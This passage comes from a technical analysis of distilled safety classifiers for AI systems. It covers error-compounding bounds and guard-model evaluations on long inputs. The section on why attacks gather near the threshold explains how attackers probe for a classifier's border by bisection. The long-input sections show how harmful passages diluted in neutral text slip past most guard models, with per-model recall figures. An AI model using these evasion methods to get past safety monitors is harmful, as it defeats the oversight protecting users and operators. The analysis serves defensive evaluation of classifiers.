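A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator (its ρ is unrelated to the one used here) keeps C constant however long sessions are. It compares candidate students in pairs on whole sessions. If x is the ratio of the probabilities that two students give to all the verdicts in a session, the session contributes

(√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method picks the student whose worst comparison is the least bad. An attack session can then count against student A only once, instead of 200 times, and student A wins. The constant isn't small, though. The proof gives 68, so the guarantee means little unless the best student is already very close to the teacher.

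This method is impractical for training a neural network, because it multiplies probabilities over a whole session and searches over two students at once, but it is easy to use for choosing among a few finished students. When verdicts are fixed, an operator can more simply run every candidate on the same held-out teacher-run sessions and keep the one that disagrees with the teacher in the fewest sessions. This also selects student A, but it can't produce a student better than the existing candidates.

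Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a different training method could be both efficient and nearly ideal. For models that apply adjustable weights to fixed features, they show that no efficient method can make C grow more slowly than every power of T, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. This result does not rule out growth like √T.

When there are only two possible outputs, extra computation gives a partial improvement. The algorithm learns blocks of K successive outputs as single units, which reduces the factor from T, the number of decisions, to about T/K. With 200 decisions and blocks of five, the factor falls from 200 to about 40. The data and computation needed grow very quickly with K. The result assumes that each new input is just the previous one plus the latest output, with no reply from a user or agent. It otherwise looks well suited to safety classifiers,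 because safe and unsafe are two outputs and a linear probe applies weights to fixed features.

### What soft scores add

Ordinary training on the teacher's soft scores doesn't solve the problems above, because its loss is still a sum over decisions and still grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's verdict approaches zero. The smoothed loss helps because it puts the teacher's probability inside the logarithm, next to the student's.

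Rohatgi and colleagues describe a stronger use of the same information. Let P_student be the student's probability for all the verdicts in a session, obtained by multiplying its T separate probabilities, and let P_teacher be the teacher's. Training then minimises

−log(P_student + P_teacher)

summed over sessions. This keeps C constant, because even a student that gives a session zero probability incurs only a limited penalty for it. The researchers don't expect anyone to find an efficient way of minimising this loss in general. Their hardness proof doesn't cover training with the teacher's probabilities, however, so an efficient method of some kind may exist.

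These remedies don't always need soft scores. If the teacher applies a threshold, its verdict is fixed by the score, so the probability of that verdict is 1 whether the score was 0.55 or 0.99. An operator who has only hard labels can then set q = 1 and P_teacher = 1 in the formulas. Soft scores are necessary when the teacher samples its verdicts, as a guard model that generates its answer as text may do, because the probability of the sampled verdict then varies and a hard label doesn't record it.

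### Replies and later work

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth in C comes from the choice of distance. The paper measures the gap between whole sessions by forward KL divergence, which log loss minimises, and the approximation factor is then only slightly above 1. Session length instead affects the statistical error, which grows in proportion to T but shrinks with more training sessions. The result requires a limit on the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities.

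By this measure, choosing by log loss gives the right student in the example above, because the KL divergence is 0.183 for student A and 0.120 for student B. But KL can greatly overstate the harm from a student's errors. The extra harm is at most R√(KL/2), which is about 0.30R for student A, although that student departs from the teacher in only 0.1% of sessions. The smallest KL that any student can reach also tends to grow with session length, since KL is a sum over decisions. KL is therefore better for deployments where the operator wants to count every error, and Hellinger distance for those where a single error can ruin a session.

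Letting the teacher label the student's own sessions, as DAgger does, has a separate weakness when the student is too small to copy the teacher. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) construct a case in which a bad student often reaches a situation that a much better student would handle badly but almost never reach. The better student therefore looks worse on the bad student's sessions, so training can keep the bad one for a very long time.

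Their remedy gives less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach, and caps the total loss from any one session at 1. One version keeps C constant in Hellinger distance. The algorithm works through a finite list of candidates. Liu and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

For teacher-run sessions, they offer a simpler objective that adds up the reverse KL over a session and applies the same cap. Its guarantee needs soft scores, because reverse KL is infinite if the student gives any probability to a verdict that the teacher rules out. They also find that learning from student-run sessions can take far more data if the teacher provides only the probability of the action the student took than if it provides the probabilities of all actions. This makes no difference for a classifier with two verdicts, since the probability of one determines the other.

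Experiments partly support the concern about length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports tests of expert distillation on tasks of 50 to 450 steps in which the student sees only part of the situation. Error depended strongly on the number of steps with behaviour cloning and less so with DAgger, probably because the DAgger students could recover from mistakes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats a student that can't match its expert as the realistic case. According to Liu and colleagues, its approach avoids quadratic growth in error if the available students meet an extra condition.

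On-policy distillation also has an advantage when student and teacher share an architecture, so misspecification can't fully explain it. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to random mistakes by the teacher. If the teacher errs with probability η at each of T decisions, the number of recorded sessions needed to match an error-free teacher grows roughly like (1 − η)^−T. For 200 decisions, the student needs about 2.7 times as many sessions if η is 0.5%, and about 28,500 times as many if η is 5%. Querying the teacher on the student's own sessions avoids this exponential growth. However, this analysis assumes that mistakes are random, and a guard model's mistakes are often systematic. If the teacher always passes one type of attack, querying it on the student's sessions will produce the same wrong label.

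## Why smoothness bounds fail for discrete verdicts, and what replaces them

The bounds so far count the decisions on which student and teacher disagree. Control theory and numerical analysis use bounds that track the distance between two systems and how fast it grows. These bounds allow for errors that fade by themselves, so they can look much better than the quadratic bound. But they require smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only a little, and a small change can flip a verdict from safe to unsafe.

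### The geometric bound

Suppose that student and teacher each run a copy of the same process from the same starting point, and let e(t) be the distance between the copies after t steps. At each step, the existing gap grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L, and the student's own error adds at most δ:

e(t + 1) ≤ L × e(t) + δ.

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the result of a step can change relative to a change in its input. The gap is at most δ after one step, δ + Lδ after two, and so on. After T steps,

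e(T) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = δ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply Tδ. With δ = 0.005, the bound takes these values:

| L | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 1.05 | 0.17 | 1,729 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds δ/(1 − L). When L is 1, errors add up. When L is above 1, each error keeps growing and the bound rises exponentially. These cases are hard to tell apart over 20 steps, so a short test reveals little about how errors will grow in a long session.

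*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this reasoning to bound the error of a learned model that predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that predict their own internal states, and gives an example with L = 1 in which the squared error after H steps is exactly H times the squared error after one. Any general bound for L = 1 must therefore grow with the number of steps.

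### A case where smoothness holds

*TamedFlow* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a geometric bound for distilled image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in small steps. At each step, a network computes a direction of change, called a velocity, and the program moves the image a short distance that way. The teacher had 675 million parameters and the student had 130 million.

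Let v be the largest difference between the two models' velocities along the teacher's path, h the step size, and C a limit on how strongly the student's velocity responds to a change in the image. After K steps from the same image, the distance between the student's result and the teacher's is at most

(v/C) × [(1 + hC)^K − 1].

This is the geometric bound with L = 1 + hC and δ = hv. The assumption fits because an image is a list of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, and the network's output changes smoothly with them. L can't fall below 1, even if the steps pull the two paths together, because the proof allows only for changes that widen the gap.

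A full image takes 50 steps, so h is 0.02. If C were 5, L would be 1.1, and the bound would be 3.3 times a single step's error after three steps but 1,164 times after 50. In this system, the student runs only three steps at a time. A small network then scores the result, and if the score is too low, the program discards the three steps and the teacher takes one step instead.

Cheng and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The teacher scored 2.35, the student alone 5.56, and the combined system 2.58 at 2.25 times the teacher's speed. Part of the training let the student run several steps on its own and penalised the distance between its endpoint and the teacher's. Without that penalty, the combined system's FID rose to 4.15. Without a separate penalty on velocity errors along the teacher's path, it rose only to 2.71. Training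 the student on its own intermediate images therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, which fits the case for DAgger. The researchers stress that their formula is an upper limit and that they did not measure how fast errors actually grow.

The moving average of a safety classifier's scores can also meet the smoothness assumption. In Anthropic's cascade, each new average is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the latest logit. If a student's logits never differ from its teacher's by more than d, the gap between their averages follows the recursion above with L = 1 − α and δ = αd. The limit δ/(1 − L) is then d, so the averages never differ by more than d, however long the response. The smoothness assumption fails when the system compares the average with a threshold.

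### The jump at the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.501 gives the verdict "unsafe" (1) and a score of 0.499 gives "safe" (0). The verdicts differ by 1 while the scores differ by 0.002, so L must be at least 500. For scores of 0.5001 and 0.4999, L must be at least 5,000. Two scores on opposite sides of the threshold can be as close as we like, so no finite L exists and the geometric bound doesn't apply.

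The agent's response to the verdict widens the gap further. After opposite verdicts, the two sessions may have little in common, even if their scores were almost the same. Training the student on soft scores doesn't change this, since the agent receives only the verdict.

### The margin argument

Close scores do guarantee equal verdicts if they are far enough from the threshold. Let s be the teacher's score, ŝ the student's, and θ the threshold that both use, and choose any positive margin γ. If s is more than γ away from θ, and ŝ is within γ of s, then both scores are on the same side of the threshold. The verdicts can therefore differ only if the teacher's score is near the threshold or the two scores are far apart:

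disagreement rate ≤ P(|s − θ| ≤ γ) + P(|s − ŝ| > γ).

The inequality holds for every γ, so an operator can try several values and keep the lowest result. Some invented figures show the trade-off:

| γ | Teacher's score within γ of the threshold | Scores differ by more than γ | Bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 3% | 3.05% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 1.52% |

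As the margin grows, more inputs are borderline but fewer score differences are large enough to matter. The middle row gives the 0.5% used in the running example. The true rate may be lower, because many inputs near the threshold still get the same verdict from both models.

A small average score difference only weakly limits the disagreement rate. If the average is m, the share of inputs with a difference above γ is at most m/γ. If the share of inputs within γ of the threshold is also at most cγ, the disagreement rate is at most m/γ + cγ. This bound is smallest at γ = √(m/c), where it equals 2√(cm). In the table's middle row, c is 0.3% divided by 0.05, or 0.06. An average score difference of 0.001 then guarantees only that the disagreement rate is at most about 1.5%. To guarantee 0.5%, the operator would have to cut the average difference to about 0.0001.

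The guarantee improves if borderline inputs are rarer. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) studies classifiers that estimate a probability and then apply a threshold of one half. Its condition limits the share of inputs whose true probability is within t of one half to a multiple of t^α. Under this condition, the excess error of some of these classifiers can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The same condition, applied to the teacher's score instead of the true probability, makes the bound above shrink like m^(α/(1+α)), which is √m for α = 1 and close to m for large α. A teacher whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1 has this kind of margin.

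An operator can also remove the first term by letting the student decide only when its score is more than γ from the threshold and passing all other inputs to the teacher. The student and teacher can then disagree only when their scores differ by more than γ. In the example with γ = 0.05, this lowers the upper bound on disagreements from 0.5% to 0.2% of inputs.

### Why attacks gather near the threshold

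The margin argument depends on how many inputs are borderline, and ordinary traffic is a poor guide to this when someone is trying to get past the classifier. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.95. The attacker can lower the score by making the request vaguer or disguising it, but such changes tend to make the answer less useful. The attacker therefore has reason to stop at the first version that passes, which is likely to score just below the threshold.

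An attacker who sees only verdicts can find the border too. The attacker starts with one message the classifier flags and one it passes, tests a version roughly halfway between them, and repeats with whichever half still contains the border. If each test halves the distance between the two messages, ten tests shrink it about a thousandfold. Harmless users do something similar when they reword a refused question until it goes through.

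These messages cluster around the student's threshold because the student gives the verdicts. Where the two models' scores are close, the messages are also near the teacher's threshold, and a tiny difference between the scores decides whether the verdicts match. The attacker keeps only the versions that the student passes, so any disagreement is over a harmful message that the teacher would have caught.

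Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack and that 60% of attacks score within 0.05 of the teacher's threshold. These borderline attacks raise the borderline share of all traffic from 0.3% to only about 0.306%. But for attacks alone, the first term of the bound is 60%, so the bound guarantees very little agreement on the inputs where agreement matters most.

Passing borderline inputs to the teacher helps against this. With a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.05, an attacker must push the student's score below 0.45, so a message the teacher would have flagged gets through only if the two scores differ by more than 0.05. But attackers can search for such messages directly, and the margin doesn't protect against a message that the teacher scores at 0.9 and the student at 0.1. Ruling these out would require a limit on the score difference that holds for every input, not just on average.

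### Counting sessions that are off course

The margin argument covers a single decision. For a whole session with feedback, we can restore the geometric bound by defining the distance between the two copies of the session as 0 if they are in the same state and 1 if they are not. The average distance is then the probability that the student's session is in a different state from the other copy.

Let κ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next state given any two different histories. *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) defines this quantity under its usual name, Dobrushin's coefficient. If κ is 0, the next state doesn't depend on the history. If κ is 1, some pairs of histories give distributions that don't overlap, or that overlap arbitrarily little. If κ is between 0 and 1, we can link the randomness in two copies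 of the process so that, when they are in different states, they reach the same state at the next step with probability at least 1 − κ.

Let b(t) be the probability of being off course after decision t. The session is off course after the next decision only if it was already off course and didn't rejoin, or if student and teacher disagree anew:

b(t + 1) ≤ κ × b(t) + ε.

This is the earlier recursion with κ in place of L and the disagreement rate ε in place of δ. Therefore

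b(T) ≤ ε(1 − κ^T)/(1 − κ) < ε/(1 − κ).

Since κ can't exceed 1, exponential growth is impossible. In the running example, where ε is 0.5% and T is 200, the limits are:

| κ | Chance of being off course at the last decision | Expected off-course decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 43% | 57 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 |

With κ = 0.9, the session has at most about 10 extra wrong verdicts. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where a 10% chance of recovery at each decision led to about 9. With κ = 1, the bound becomes the quadratic bound for a constant disagreement rate.

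Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, prove a general version of this result for Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. They studied statistical simulations that replace each exact step with an approximation that takes less computation, much as a student model replaces its teacher. They conclude that if the effect of a process's starting point fades quickly, the process is also insensitive to small errors in its steps.

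The theorem uses the largest one-step error in any state, which is no help when each model always gives the same verdict in a given state. Two such models either agree or disagree in each state, so the largest error can be 1 even if they disagree in only one. The proof also works with an average disagreement rate, but which sessions to average over depends on which model makes the decisions when κ holds. If an operator measures the rate ε in teacher-run sessions, κ must hold when the student makes the decisions. If κ holds only when the teacher makes them, the formula needs ε′, the disagreement rate in student-run sessions.

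### When histories merge

Both models can have κ = 0.9 if the session has a 10% chance of a fresh start at every step, whatever has happened before. An agent might clear its context and begin the next part of its task. Without something like this, κ can easily be 1, because if the state includes the complete transcript, two sessions with different transcripts can never be in the same state again.

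Sessions can merge, though not immediately, if the classifier and the agent read only recent material. If they read the last four steps, the sessions need four identical steps in a row to merge. The same argument works over blocks of m steps. If the state distributions from any two histories are within total variation distance κₘ after m steps, the chance of being off course is at most mε/(1 − κₘ). With m = 4 and κₘ = 0.6, the bound is again 5%.

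It is hard to show that real conversations behave this way. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which is about compressing a language model's working memory, assumes a forgetting property of this kind as a separate hypothesis. The paper distinguishes this property, which concerns how much an early event still influences what happens later, from the finding that a model's predictions barely change when it loses its oldest context. An early mistake can influence a session long after it has dropped out of the context, for instance if the agent deleted a file.

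As with the recovery cost u, one bad case is enough to make the bound useless. If an attacker who has stolen a password can control the rest of the session, histories with and without the theft may never merge, in which case κ is 1. Rudolf and Schweizer also give a version that allows larger one-step errors in some states if the approximate process rarely enters them, but it still requires the influence of the original process's past to fade.

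Forgetting also has a drawback for safety, because the effect of an early warning sign fades along with that of an early mistake. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) assumes the same contraction in total variation and concludes that the difference between a correct and an incorrect history fades exponentially over a long chain of reasoning. The paper describes the assumption as an idealisation that it doesn't derive. With κ = 0.9, a difference in the first message changes the probability of any later state by at most about 35 percentage points after ten steps and 0.5 percentage points after 50.

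### An apparently opposite result for continuous actions

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that errors compound at most polynomially when actions are discrete, such as choosing a word, but can compound exponentially when actions are continuous, such as setting the force of a robot's motor. This result seems to contradict the geometric bound, which works for smooth, continuous systems and fails for verdicts.

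The tasks they study look harmless. The expert is smooth and always takes the same action in the same state. The system is stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when the control inputs are fixed in advance. Even so, there are tasks on which a learner can make its error on the expert's data as small as some ε(n), for n recorded runs, while its extra cost in use is at least a constant times

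1.05^H × ε(n)

after H steps, up to a fixed ceiling. For 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result holds for every training method that uses only recorded runs and produces a "simple" controller, one that is smooth and has either no randomness or the same amount in every state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recorded runs are not enough to determine which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any simple controller that imitates well makes one of the two systems unstable. For that system L is above 1, so the geometric bound allows exponential growth.

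In simulations of such a system, the errors of ordinary behaviour cloning kept growing. Applying random inputs or no input at all caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned controller.

### Which distance can a student learn?

The two results fit together once we consider what can be learned from the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues give two ways to limit the extra cost. The total cost from some point onwards is a function of the action taken there.

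1. If this cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action, the extra cost is at most L times the summed distance between the learner's actions and the expert's.
2. If this cost always lies between 0 and B, the extra cost is at most B times the expected number of steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's at all.

Unlike the first limit, which requires smoothness, the second holds for any system, but it is useful only if the learner can often match the expert exactly. For a classifier, B is at most T and the expected number of disagreements is Tε, so the second limit is the quadratic bound again.

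When actions are continuous, a learner can't reliably match its target exactly, even if it gets close. Suppose a learner sees n points on an unknown curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and the curve's slope is never steeper than 1. By connecting the points, the learner can get within about 1/n of the curve. But its answer at a new point is almost never exactly right, so its exact-match error rate is 100%, however large n is.

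Now suppose the unknown curve is a verdict that is "safe" up to some cut-off and "unsafe" beyond it. The jump at the cut-off breaks the smoothness bound, but it also makes exact agreement possible away from the cut-off. After n examples, the learner knows the cut-off to within about 1/n. It gives the right verdict everywhere outside that gap, so its disagreement rate is also about 1/n.

This puts a classifier that outputs only verdicts on the discrete side, where errors can't compound exponentially. A classifier would be on the continuous side if its score directly controlled something, such as how much freedom an agent had at the next step. The student's scores would almost never match the teacher's exactly, so how errors grow would depend on whether the system is stable when the student's scores control it. Records of sessions run by the teacher may not show this.

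Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around the problem. Behaviour cloning works if the expert's runs vary enough to cover the states around its usual path. More complex controllers, such as diffusion models and those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the exponential growth on the hard examples. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

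Many robot controllers divide continuous actions into a limited number of discrete ones. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) reports that predicting discrete actions works better than predicting continuous values. But a controller that predicts each part of an action separately can combine parts of two good actions into a bad one. A classifier with a separate output for each hazard category could produce inconsistent combinations in the same way, though one with a single safe-or-unsafe output can't.

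### Rounding continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues warn that errors from rounding continuous actions can themselves compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) works out when this happens. A quantizer replaces each continuous action with one from a finite list. A threshold is an extreme case, since it replaces every score with one of two verdicts.

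They prove that the damage grows at most quadratically under two conditions. The system must be stable, so that the effect of a different action fades over time. The controller must also have total variation continuity, which means that in two nearby states it chooses each action with nearly the same probability. If the rounding error is q, then for an expert whose rounded actions are partly random, the extra cost over H steps is at most a constant times

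H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²q.

Here |Π| is the number of controllers that training chooses among, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is now the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks only the first term. The rounding error remains because the training data never include the expert's exact actions.

Lipschitz continuity, which only requires nearby states to lead to nearby actions, is not enough. Cao and Xie's example is a system in which the next state is Ax + Bu for state x and action u. The expert chooses u = Kx + c, and the learner chooses u = Kx, so its action is always off by just c in any given state. The gap between their states after T steps is

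Bc[(A + BK)^T − 1]/(A + BK − 1),

which is the geometric bound with L = A + BK. The system is stable by itself if A is between −1 and 1, but this doesn't keep A + BK below 1. With A = 0.5, B = 1, K = 0.6 and c = 0.001, L is 1.1 and the gap after 100 steps is about 138.

Deterministic controllers almost never have total variation continuity, because if two actions differ even slightly, the total variation distance between them is 1. Cao and Xie fix this for controllers by ignoring differences between actions below some tolerance. If the quantizer divides the range into equal bins with an error of at most q, a tolerance above 2q is enough. This fix doesn't work for verdicts. Rounding a score to 0 or 1 can change it by up to 0.5, so the tolerance would have to be above 1, and opposite verdicts would count as the same.

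Randomizing verdicts would restore continuity. If a classifier flagged each input with a probability equal to its score, scores of 0.501 and 0.499 would lead to almost the same behaviour. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a bound that covers this case. If two controllers' choices are within total variation ε after every history that either can reach, their behaviour over T steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If two classifiers' scores are always within 0.005 of each other, the bound over 200 decisions is 63%. The bound assumes neither recovery nor independence, but it requires the scores to be close after every such history.

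Random verdicts would be a bad idea for most safety classifiers, since a harmful message that scored 0.9 would get through one time in ten. Drawing the threshold at random between 0.45 and 0.55 would limit the randomness to borderline inputs. But a message that scored 0.52 would still pass 30% of the time, and a user who sent it ten times would have a 97% chance of getting it through at least once.

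Cao and Xie also show that a quantizer can be accurate on average and still cause a large loss. In their example, the next state is 0.2x + 0.3u and the expert chooses u = arctan(x), so the state roughly halves at each step and settles at zero. The cost of a step is the difference between the chosen action and arctan(x). The quantizer is nearly exact except in three places. With one set of numbers that fits their construction, these are:

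- Within 0.0065 of zero, it gives an action of 0.04 instead of roughly 0, which moves the state to about 0.012.
- Between 0.007 and 0.017, it gives 1 instead of about 0.01, which moves the state to about 0.302.
- Around 0.302, it gives −0.146 instead of 0.293, which moves the state back to about 0.017.

The last two errors then repeat forever. When the expert controls the system, the state passes through the second zone in at most two steps and then stays near zero, so the average rounding error over 200 steps is only about 0.05. When the rounded actions control it, the state usually enters the cycle within about a dozen steps, even though the system is stable and the expert is smooth. The average cost from then on is about 0.7 per step.

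A student classifier could have a similar trap. Suppose it occasionally blocks a harmless action and also flags almost any action that follows a refusal. A good teacher rarely refuses harmless actions, so the second fault would hardly affect the disagreement rate measured in teacher-run sessions. In student-run sessions, however, one wrong block could lead to a long series of them.

Cao and Xie's own remedy is to learn a model of the system as well. The controller then chooses all its actions in a simulated session that stays close to the expert's, and the program carries them out in the real system without looking at the real states. This reduces the rounding term from H²q to Hq without requiring total variation continuity. It can't work for a safety classifier, which has to judge the action an agent is really about to take.

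## Long conversations and long inputs

The calculations so far mostly use one disagreement rate for a whole session, but the rate can rise as the session goes on. Many classifiers reprocess the entire conversation at every turn, so their inputs keep getting longer. If such a classifier makes more mistakes late in a session, the cause may be its own earlier mistakes or texts longer than those it was trained on. Most of the evidence on safety classifiers concerns long texts. A decline isn't inevitable, since the share of planted commands that Claude Code's classifier blocked stayed flat as sessions lengthened.

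### Harmful passages in neutral text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open guard models in 15 configurations, with two of the models run in both a strict and a loose setting. They took short labeled passages from 17 safety benchmarks and padded each with neutral Wikipedia text to a total of 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between.

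| Guard | Harmful inputs flagged, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless inputs passed, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
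| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.2% | 23.6% | 14.6% | 89.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 56.5% | 39.3% | 10.3% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
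| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, loose | 51.5% | 34.4% | 8.1% | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

On average, the share of harmful inputs flagged fell from 73% to 23%, while the share of harmless inputs passed rose only from 86.7% to 88.0%. That small rise combines two opposite trends. Most guards passed more harmless inputs as the text grew longer, because they labeled nearly everything safe. WildGuard and Nemotron Guard V3 passed far fewer, mainly because more than a third of their outputs at the longest length were unreadable, and the researchers counted every unreadable output as an error. Part of WildGuard's sharp drop on harmful inputs is therefore probably a formatting failure, which an operator could handle by blocking the input whenever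 the guard gives no clear answer.

The guards flagged harmful passages most often when they were at the very beginning or end. For user prompts of 16,384 words, they flagged about 31 percentage points more of these passages than of those in the middle. The type of surrounding text also mattered. In a smaller test of six guards, the average share flagged fell from 69% to 27% when the filler came from real chatbot conversations, and from 84% to 49% when it was computer code. That test had only about 50 harmful passages at each length. The conversations were also unrelated to the harmful passages, so the test doesn't represent a user who gradually works towards a harmful request.

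### Dilution and length

In a longer input, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text, and the guard has more text to process. Chen and colleagues separated these two effects by filling the whole input with copies of the harmful passage, so that length grew without dilution. Recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler, so about a third of the loss remained without dilution. The effect of length alone could be larger, because the longer inputs in this control also gave the guard more copies of the harmful passage to detect.

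The way these models read explains why dilution matters. They combine information from different parts of a text through attention heads, each of which gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that k of the n tokens in an input are harmful and that a head gives each of them r times the weight of a neutral token. The harmful passage then receives this share of the head's attention:

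kr / (kr + n − k).

With k = 100 and r = 50, the share is 97% for an input of 256 tokens and 13% for one of 32,768. To keep the share constant, r would have to grow roughly in proportion to input length.

The researchers measured attention in six guards at the position where each produces its verdict. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. When the input contained repeated copies of the passage, attention to harmful text rose and the gap stayed about the same in most models. Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, less attention to the passage was associated with a smaller gap (a correlation of 0.65 after controlling for length), and a smaller gap was associated with lower recall (0.83).

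These correlations don't prove that lost attention causes the misses, so the researchers also intervened directly. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the harmful passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the passage and leaving an equal amount of neutral text lowered recall only to 24.0%, so some of the guards' correct verdicts on long inputs may have little to do with the harmful content. In another test, the researchers increased attention to the passage eightfold in the most selective 5% of heads. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage therefore affects recall, but restoring it in a few heads recovers only a small part of the loss.

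### Faster growth without compounding

None of this involves feedback, because every input was separate and no verdict affected another. Errors can still grow faster than session length. Suppose each turn adds the same amount of text and the disagreement rate at decision t is ct. The expected number of disagreements in a session of T decisions is then

cT(T + 1)/2.

With c = 0.005%, the average disagreement rate over 200 decisions is about 0.5%, as in the running example, and the expected number of disagreements is 1. Over 400 decisions, the expected number is 4. Compounding can produce the same quadratic growth, so an operator who finds it in a log can't conclude that early errors are causing later ones.

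Replaying recorded conversations can help distinguish errors caused by the inputs from errors caused by feedback, where the classifier's earlier outputs affect its later ones. If its verdicts don't change anything during the replay and it keeps no notes, any rise in errors with turn number must come from the inputs. A steeper rise in comparable live sessions would suggest feedback.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to distilled classifiers, because Chen and colleagues don't report which guards learned from a larger model's labels. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers say it learned partly from another guard model's classifications, but this doesn't establish that the other model was larger. Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall fell by 66 points in the strict setting and 43 in the loose one, compared with 54 and 46 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. These results don't clearly indicate that learning from another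 guard makes the problem worse.

A student could still inherit the weakness if its teacher labelled long inputs. Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher in the CPU study, caught only 14.5% of harmful inputs at the longest length, so a student that copied it perfectly would miss the rest.

The disagreement rate can fall while both models get worse. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma show how this happens, although ShieldGemma isn't a student of Llama Guard 3. At 256 words, Llama Guard 3 flagged 66.1% of harmful inputs and ShieldGemma flagged 41.5%, so they disagreed on at least 24.7%. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma flagged nothing, so they disagreed only on the 14.5% that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

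### Splitting the input

The simplest remedy for dilution is to cut the input into chunks, run the guard on each one, and flag the whole input if any chunk is flagged. On the longest inputs, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to between 76 and 78 out of 100, depending on chunk size. On 256-word inputs, it lowered F1 slightly.

More chunks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With 64-word chunks, the guards wrongly flagged 22% of harmless inputs at 256 words (four chunks) and 75% at 32,768 words (512 chunks). With 512-word chunks, the rate rose from 14% to 35% over the same input lengths. The longer inputs then had 63 extra chunks, which contained mostly neutral text. If false alarms on those chunks were independent, a rate of about 0.4% per chunk would be enough to explain the increase. The rate might be higher for ordinary documents, because Chen and colleagues removed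 any filler text that at least one of a group of guards flagged.

They therefore chose the chunk size based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response, and kept any "unsafe" verdict the guard gave the full text. On held-out examples of all lengths, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but false alarms rose from 16.9% to 29.4%, and the longest inputs took almost three times as much processing. Across five benchmarks, both Nemotron guards gained about 40 points, while PolyGuard, which already handled long text well, did not improve.

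Sharpening the attention of the selective heads instead gave an F1 of 76.4 and a false alarm rate of 21.9%. This took less processing but requires access to the guard's internals.

### Probes on very long prompts

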